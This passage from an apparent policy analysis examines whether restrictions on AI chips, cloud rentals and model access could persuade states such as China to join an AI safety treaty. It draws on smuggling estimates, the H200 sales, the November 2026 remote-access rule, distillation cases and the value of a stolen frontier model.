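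This offer would have an effect only if China believed it, but Belfield himself expects the current controls to last for the foreseeable future because both American parties support them. Trager and colleagues likewise require certification for buying chips but don't guarantee access to certified buyers, since governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

Suppose China values access to advanced chips at 10 and the burden of joining the agreement at 4. If joining were certain to restore access, China would gain 6. If it saw only a 30 per cent chance that the United States would lift its export controls, the offer would be worth 3, less than the burden of joining, and China would do better to stay out. Congress could make the offer more believable by passing a law that ended the controls once inspectors were satisfied. But the controls are also meant to limit China's power, so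 Congress would have to give up that aim in return for safer Chinese AI.

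## What restrictions on chips, cloud and models have achieved

No AI treaty yet bans trade with outsiders, so the nearest evidence comes from national export controls and the rules AI companies set for their customers. Most of these measures aim to deny outsiders a capability, not to persuade them to join an agreement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has not offered to lift the restrictions if China accepts limits on AI.

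China had no agreement to join, so its response is weak evidence on whether a trade ban can bring in a reluctant state. It is better evidence on how much an outsider loses, how much of that loss it can make up at home or through smugglers, and whether suppliers keep refusing to sell, all of which matter to the tipping point. In a few other cases, American officials offered chips on conditions, which is closer to offering membership of a treaty.

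Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) distinguishes three aims of chip policy: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage over other governments. Leverage is closest to the purpose of a non-party trade ban, and it works only if the other government expects to get chips by complying. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) notes that officials may also restrict exports simply to hold back a competitor, and cites US controls on China as an extreme example.

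### Shares of the world's computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for all other countries combined. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculated this from customs records and estimates of each country's domestic production.

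Companies keep some chips abroad, so a country's share by ownership can differ from its share by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent. An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent. That count covered only large clusters of chips, so China's share did not necessarily fall from 15 to 10 per cent.

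American companies would probably have bought most of the world's AI chips even without the controls, since they were spending the most on data centres, so these shares don't measure the controls' effect. A better guide is what happened when Chinese companies wanted more chips and had to make, smuggle or rent them.

### What China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, and each Huawei chip is much weaker. Epoch AI compares their output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) with the same total arithmetic speed on paper. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent allowing for error in the estimates. The practical gap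 is probably wider, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip idle.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. The tightest limit on production is high-bandwidth memory, memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. About a third, or 510,000, depend on foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

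American controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, and so argues for keeping the controls.

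The controls on equipment seem to have held better than the controls on chips. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, but a chipmaking machine the size of a bus needs its maker's engineers to install and service it. This supports the stricter treatment of equipment in the proposed superintelligence treaties. However, the forecasts assume that the Netherlands and Japan will keep refusing to sell, and that Chinese engineers won't find an unexpected way around the controls.

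Huawei's chips are less of a handicap for running models than for training them. When a model produces text, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with the fastest memory, which moves 4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and moves 8 terabytes a second. On those figures, a buyer gets the same memory speed per dollar from either company, even though Nvidia offers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar.

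It is less clear how far China can train a frontier model on its own chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, optimised its V4 model of April 2026 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it had used them for part of the training. But Tech Buzz China points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training ran on its chips. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words and fragments of words, is by far the most expensive.

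China can also build large data centres without Nvidia chips, though not as large as the world's biggest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The controls have also led Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia over the year to early 2026 as the main source of AI computing power in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to roughly 8 per cent, partly because of American restrictions and partly because Beijing pushed companies to buy Chinese chips. Access to Nvidia's chips becomes a slightly weaker inducement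 with each year that Chinese companies buy from Huawei.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first starts from the supply side, using indictments and press investigations which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted to China or went missing on the way to other countries. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips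 than Nvidia could find in the company's data centres. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect. If the known cases delivered 200,000 chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI allowed for that whole range and took 25 per cent as its middle value, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

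The second method starts from the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells a year (from about 200 to 12,000) and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, against 530,000 for the first method. The two methods rely on some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

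Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The study found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from this study.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this route alone could account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, also found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes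 had probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips themselves.

Smuggled chips cost roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price and come without the manufacturer's support. This is a heavy burden for a company that needs thousands of chips, but a government that badly wants a few can bear it. Smuggling has helped China more than it helped users of CFCs, who could still get refills legally somewhere. Even so, the 660,000 chips that smugglers supplied over several years amount to less than two weeks of Nvidia's 2026 output.

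### The chips China turned down

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms of the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the American government collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips.

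In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing had begun to require its own import licences. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries but required most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, so the two governments' rules together left very few places where Chinese companies could use them.

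By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed by Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* puts its licensed sales to China in the quarter to October at $2.4 billion. Spread over all 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a tenth of the price of a B300. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

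This is the closest the United States has come to offering China chips with conditions attached, and the conditions were light. China did not have to limit its AI research or admit inspectors to its data centres. The Chinese government still kept most of the chips out, although Chinese companies wanted them. If the government would rather protect its own chip industry than accept H200s with a tariff and some paperwork, it is unlikely to accept intrusive inspections to get them.

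There are other possible explanations. The H200 was already old, and China might pay much more for Nvidia's best chips, which smugglers have been selling there at a premium. Beijing may also have doubted that the supply would last and not wanted Chinese companies to depend on it. The United States had restricted the H20, an earlier chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

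American officials did not check the buyers very thoroughly. They cleared New Matrix, but the New York Times visited the company's registered address and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. If other sales had similar checks, the promises Chinese buyers made to get the chips may have meant little.

### Renting chips abroad

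A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips can rent them from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. It sends its data over the internet, uses the chips to train or run its model, and downloads the result, so no chip enters China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this was legal for years because American officials had advised that someone who provides computing capacity does not ship anything to the user. Pacific Forum describes Malaysia as a hub for both smuggled chips and lawful computing investment by Chinese companies.

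The rental business seems to be much larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that new American restrictions on rentals could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may also include sales to other customers in countries that now need licences, so it only roughly indicates how much Chinese companies rent.

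Those restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chips (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies.

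The licensing threshold is about the capacity of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Malaysian data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, but not 800. It would also need a licence to rent the company 400 at each of two sites that share work over a network, because the rule adds linked sites together. The rule apparently doesn't add up unconnected sites, so a company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running copies of a finished one.

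The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving a Chinese company with chips it bought for other customers needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule gave data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. It is too early to know how many will apply, drop their Chinese customers or do neither.

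A cloud provider can easily see who pays the bill, how many chips a customer rents and how busy those chips are. It usually can't see what the customer is computing, because customers won't hand over their data and providers promise not to look. It also can't tell from an invoice who owns a company registered in Singapore. Under its new rule, the US Commerce Department therefore expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners and give the results to chip suppliers. If a data centre won't provide them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

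The provider must also look beyond its own customer, because a licence is also required if the customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a company in a restricted country, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts, which retailers and social media companies use, are exempt. A provider that can't inspect the computation will have trouble telling whether a Chinese social media company is ranking videos or training a language model.

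The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate rented computing. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures without specifying them.

So far, though, enforcement looks cheap for the main supplier. Nvidia said that the rule would have no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, this low cost makes the threat more credible. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia would lose a sale each time it refused a buyer, and it would have much more reason to lobby against the ban.

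### Access to models

American law controls models much less than chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Apart from the new limits on data centres, developers mostly decide who can use their models.

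The leading American developers refuse Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking software connections from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies in China or other unsupported countries. Customers can easily get round a block based on location by connecting through another country. Blocking by ownership is harder to evade, but it depends on the same checks that cloud providers find difficult.

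Customers in blocked countries usually get around restrictions on models through resellers, which open accounts in a permitted country, submit the customers' questions and pass back the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it had an interest in publicising the case. Its figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy human user could reach in a few months, and this helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

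According to Anthropic, the purpose was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Distillation doesn't copy the weights, but it can transfer some of the skill at a fraction of the original cost. It also makes partial enforcement less useful, because the rival keeps the answers and the model it trained on them even if the original developer finds and closes the accounts after six months.

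Open-weight models limit the damage that even a perfect block on access to closed models could do. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. An outsider that loses access to a closed model can therefore download one of similar ability about four months later, though it needs the chips and has to run the model itself. That delay could matter a great deal in cyber warfare, where the side that finds software flaws first can use them first, but it would make little difference to most businesses.

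The lag is an average from tests of general ability, and it could change. Several of the best open-weight models come from China, and their developers may stop publishing weights once the models become valuable enough. An AI agreement could also forbid its members to publish weights. Stricter controls on resellers might lengthen the lag if distillation is part of why it is so short.

Some developers have gone further and given their most capable models only to selected customers, mainly because of worries about hacking. Resellers have a harder time hiding among a few dozen vetted users than among millions. But limiting legitimate access also increases what a government gains by stealing the model.

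### What buyers accepted in return for chips

The most useful question for a treaty is whether anyone has accepted obligations in order to get chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have tested this on a large scale. It allowed most countries to import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents each between 2025 and 2027, and doubled the limit for any government that signed an agreement with the United States on protecting the technology. Close allies faced almost no limits. The Carnegie Endowment criticised the rule for not explaining how other countries could join this group, which would have been worth much more to them than a doubled limit.

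The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, before it was clear how many governments would sign. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had warned that the limits would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers and open-weight models. Epoch AI's production figures suggest that Huawei could not have supplied many of these countries, because it makes too few chips even for China. The warning about open-weight models was more plausible, because anyone can download them.

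G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the clearest case of a firm changing its behaviour. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. In December 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and it soon announced it had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding security agreement supported by the US and Emirati governments. G42 also gained a partner and access to Microsoft's software, so chips were not the only attraction.

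It is harder to tell how fully G42 complied. No independent inspector has published an account of what happened to the Huawei equipment, and another Abu Dhabi fund with close ties to G42 reportedly took over its Chinese holdings. American officials later approved chips for the Emirates, which suggests that they were satisfied or that other interests mattered more to them. The approvals were slow. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration took months to help arrange the Microsoft deal and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the Emirati government.

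The Trump administration reached a bargain with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The Emirates agreed to bring its rules against diverting technology closer to American ones, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states were good candidates for such a bargain because they had money and electricity, no chip industry to protect and no other supplier that could deliver in quantity.

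Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025, looks more like a treaty but requires less of its members. They declare that they will cooperate to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power and to protect sensitive technology. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others signed at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't entitle members to chips. In November 2026, the new American rule named Singapore as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion and required licences for advanced chips sent there. A trade restriction gives other countries little reason to sign an agreement if signing doesn't bring reliable access to the restricted goods.

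The trade minister of Malaysia, another of the five, announced shortly before the rule came out that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia probably did this to keep its supply of chips, but the United States imposed the licence requirement anyway. Washington has also threatened to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Those restrictions could cover far more than chips, and would work more like the Montreal Protocol's ban on refrigerators than its ban on CFCs.

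The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2025 that tighter controls on Southeast Asia would only move smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Brazil's inclusion on the list suggests that American officials now share this worry. A treaty with many members would have an advantage here, because each member would have to control its own re-exports.

In exchange for access to chips, governments and companies have agreed to keep the chips away from China, drop Chinese suppliers, report on their customers and invest in the United States. None has agreed to limit the AI it develops itself. These bargains are reasonable evidence that access to chips can persuade a country with no chip industry to choose a side and follow security rules. They don't show that access could persuade a country to give up a capability it considers vital, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's record with Egypt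 and Israel is a reason to doubt that it could.

### Cost, speed and evasion

| Restriction | Cost to an outsider | Speed | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Highest, since they are necessary for training and for large-scale use | Slowest, because existing chips keep working for years | Hardest on a large scale, though smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power |
| Cloud access | High, especially for a country with few chips of its own | Days in principle, 90 days for existing customers under the American rule | Moderate, through front companies and rentals below the threshold |
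| Model access | Lowest, usually about four months' delay | Immediate once the developer closes an account | Easiest, through resellers, distillation and open-weight models |

The ranking of chips and cloud access for evasion is the least certain part of this table, because the rental rule is new and nobody has yet published an estimate of how many Chinese companies rent through front companies. Renting under a false name is easier than smuggling chips across a border. But a provider that discovers the deception can cut the customer off the same day, while smuggled chips can't be recovered.

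The restrictions also depend on one another. When the United States limited only chips, Chinese companies rented them abroad, and a ban on cloud access alone would increase demand for smuggled chips. Blocking models without restricting chips and cloud access would leave an outsider free to download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips.

The relative importance of chips, cloud services and models varies by country. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, a chip industry and several good AI developers, so it would lose most from a tight and lasting ban on chips and equipment. Such a ban would have little effect at first on a country with no large data centres. That country would lose much more, and sooner, if foreign companies closed its cloud accounts, because it would then have nothing to run even a free model on.

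## Whether a trade ban could outweigh the value of a stolen model

No developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it.

### What is known about theft

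In the best-documented recent case, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI said he had planned to place more devices but that it had "no indications" that he took weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't say why he wanted the recordings. His lawyer says he will fight the charges (Entrepreneur, *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*). In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system (Attack Surface AI, *Closing the AI Security Gap*).

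Eavesdropping of this kind is more likely to yield research ideas than a model, but the ideas are valuable too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. According to the paper, such know-how is harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

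There is much more evidence of distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge. Anthropic accuses seven, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). That is about nine times the total it had blamed on three other Chinese developers in February. These accusations come from a rival company and a rival government, and none of them involves stolen weights. Google also reported more attempts to copy its models through ordinary access, but had not seen state-backed hackers attack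 frontier models directly, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

Developers' defences against a determined state look weak. RAND, an American research organisation, rates how well developers protect model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Attack Surface AI, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not states. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

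OpenAI says its security programme "is designed to protect against" nation states as well as criminals and insiders, in a statement reprinted in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The company doesn't claim to have achieved this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the company must improve "quickly and dramatically" in several areas, including the prevention of theft. Anthropic recommends level 4 for the whole industry, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If the reported ratings are right, anyone designing an AI agreement should assume that a capable state could steal a frontier model.

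### How a stolen copy changes the choice

An outsider should join an agreement if the lawful chips, services and aid it would get are worth more to it than free use of the stolen model.

Suppose a state would get benefits worth 10 from joining and lose 4 from the agreement's limits on AI, for a net gain of 6. Now suppose it steals a model worth 8 to it, which it would have to give up as a member. Joining would leave it 2 worse off, so it stays out. The members can offer more benefits or restrict more trade, but they can't take back the copy.

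A theft can also remove the tipping point. In the earlier example of 100 equal states, a state lost 8 by joining, and an outsider lost 19.8 if all the others banned trade with it. If joining also meant giving up a stolen copy worth more than 11.8, the state would stay out even when all the others had joined.

The value of a stolen model depends on what else the state could use, since the copy adds little if a free model is nearly as good. It also depends on how many chips the state has to run the model.

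### What 10,000 chips can do

The numbers in this example are illustrative. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token.

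Take a chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. While it runs a model it often waits for data, so suppose that it achieves 20 per cent of its top speed, or 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. It then produces

(2 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ÷ (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 1,000 tokens a second

and 10,000 such chips produce 10 million. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the state can run 200,000 copies at once. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost around $310 million, which many governments could afford. The 20 per cent is a guess, and the output changes in proportion to it. At 5 per cent, the chips would still produce 2.5 million tokens a second.

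If the members ban sales of new chips the next day, the state still gets its 10 million tokens a second. The ban stops it from buying another 10,000 chips and doubling its output.

The ban does much more to hold back training. Suppose the next frontier model takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. Training usually keeps chips busier, but even at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 chips would need about eight years. If methods kept improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, and the state learned of the improvements, it could start two years later and get the same result in one year. By then the leading developers would probably have better models.

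The state could also train the stolen model further, which takes far less computing than training a new one. The 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that the superintelligence drafts allow, in about three days. A ban on new chips would therefore keep this outsider far from the frontier, but the state could still exceed the treaty's limits.

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a post defending their draft, MIRI makes the broader claim that outsiders without many chips could neither train frontier models in a reasonable time nor run existing ones at a competitive cost. The example supports the claim about training. Competitive cost matters mainly to a state that wants to sell AI services, since an intelligence agency doesn't have to compete on price.

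### Chips last years and a lead lasts months

MIRI expects outsiders' stocks of chips to shrink as the chips break down and become obsolete, but it doesn't say how quickly. If, as before, a chip lasts four years, and the state's chips are evenly mixed in age, a quarter of the original stock would stop working each year.

Models seem to fall behind much faster. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has estimated that its V4 model is three to six months behind. The table assumes that the state steals a leading model on the day the ban begins and that the open-weight lag stays at four months.

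| Time since theft and ban | Chips still working | Tokens per second | Standing of the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10 million | Among the best in the world |
| 4 months | 9,170 | 9.2 million | Level with the best open-weight models |
| 1 year | 7,500 | 7.5 million | 8 months behind them |
| 2 years | 5,000 | 5 million | 20 months behind them |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 | No chips left to run it |

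The stolen model loses its lead over free models while more than 90 per cent of the state's chips still work. A ban that relied on chips wearing out would therefore put little pressure on the state during the months when the theft is worth most. After that, the state could download a free model as good as the one it stole, and the ban would hurt mainly by limiting how much AI the state could run and whether it could train a better model.

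An old model can still be useful. An accounting program written with last year's model still works just as well. Having a newer model than the other side matters more in hacking, because defenders who have one can find and repair flaws before the thief uses them.

A state that has stolen one model may steal the next. If it stole one every six months, it would stay no more than about six months behind without training any models itself. The ban would then limit only how much the state could use each copy.

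The table also assumes that members keep building better models. They would under the agreements proposed by Belfield and by Trager and colleagues, but they would stop under the superintelligence drafts. A model stolen just before the halt could then remain close to the best in the world for as long as the halt lasted, especially if members also stopped publishing weights. Chip wear would then matter much more, because the state's hardware would decline while its model kept its value. But a successful halt would also make earlier thefts more valuable, giving the thief more reason to stay out of the agreement.

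### A state with few chips

On the same assumptions, a state with 100 AI chips and no industry to make more could produce 100,000 tokens a second from a stolen model, or run 2,000 copies at once.

MIRI proposes letting new members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes and giving poorer countries technical help. If this gave the state access to 10,000 chips and a lawful model of similar quality, it could do a hundred times as much work. A government that wants AI for its hospitals, tax offices and companies would probably value that more than the stolen copy. A ban could persuade such a state to join.

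The ban would have to cover cloud access as well as chips. Otherwise the state could upload the stolen weights to rented chips in a member country, where the provider usually can't see what a customer is running. The inspectors that MIRI wants in members' large data centres would need to recognise when someone is running a stolen model, as well as when someone is training a new one.

The ban would be much less persuasive if the government wanted the model to find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid. Two thousand copies might be enough for that, and no lawful service would do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade ban was likewise less persuasive to governments that wanted chemical weapons.

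### A state with a large stock

A state with 100,000 chips can immediately generate 100 million tokens a second with the stolen model, and 75 million after a year under the ban. The state is most tempted to stay out of the agreement at the start, when the model is most advanced, but it still has all its chips then, so that is also when the ban threatens it least.

Whether the ban could change this state's choice depends on how far ahead its government looks. A government that hopes to build an AI industry over ten years will need several more generations of chips, and joining the agreement may be the only way to get them. A government that expects a war within a year has little reason to care about access to future chips.

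MIRI considers it vital that states with many advanced chips join. It would first offer them economic benefits and access to AI technology, and turn to trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if they still refused. It argues that most of these states depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Restrictions on that trade could persuade a state to join even if a ban on chips alone did not, but they would cost the members more to enforce.

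Members have more influence before they deliver the chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted security conditions while they were still waiting for large orders. Once a buyer has 100,000 chips, members can threaten only its future supply. Members could keep some of that influence by delivering an order over several years or by renting out the chips from data centres in member countries. A buyer worried about being cut off would dislike both arrangements.

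### A state with its own chip industry

China is the main example of a country that might stay outside an agreement and that makes AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips for 2026 have the combined arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. Under the same assumptions, they would generate 880 million tokens a second. If weaker software and slower memory halved the usable share, they would generate 440 million, which is still 44 times the output of the state with 10,000 chips. China could also add more chips each year.

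These chips also seem better suited to running a model than to training one. The legal and security site Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, went back to Nvidia's, and uses Huawei's to run the finished model. An earlier Reuters report said that Huawei's chips had done part of the training. Stealing a frontier model would let China skip training, which its own chips handle badly. A ban on foreign chips makes training at home harder, so it increases the value of stealing a finished model.

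A stolen model would be worth less to China than to a country with no AI developers, because Chinese companies are only about half a year behind. Giving up a stolen copy might therefore matter little in China's decision. Limits on its own AI would matter far more, and China would presumably want the United States to accept the same limits. A ban on chips is unlikely to change China's decision, though it could add to the appeal of an agreement that China already found attractive for security reasons.

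### Banning what the model makes

Members could try to make the stolen copy less valuable by refusing to buy goods or services made with it. This would resemble the Montreal Protocol's proposed ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. The Protocol's members judged that ban infeasible in 1993 because the products often carried no trace of CFCs.

Products made with a stolen model would mostly have the same problem. Even a suspicious pattern in a program's code might come from a free model or from a person who learned to write that way.

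A thief who sells access to the model itself may be easier to detect, because the original developer can put questions to the service and compare the answers with its own model's. But a close match wouldn't prove that anyone had stolen the weights. The service might run a model trained on the original's answers, a method called distillation, or it might secretly pass its customers' questions to the original. According to Infobae, Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of forwarding nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and presenting the answers as its own model's. A thief could also retrain the stolen model until its answers looked different.

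MIRI suggests a simpler rule, under which members would ban imports of AI services developed in any non-party country. Officials would need to know where a service was developed, but not whether its developer had stolen anything. This rule would also punish non-parties that had stolen nothing, and it would have little effect on a state that used a stolen model only for spying or domestic industry.

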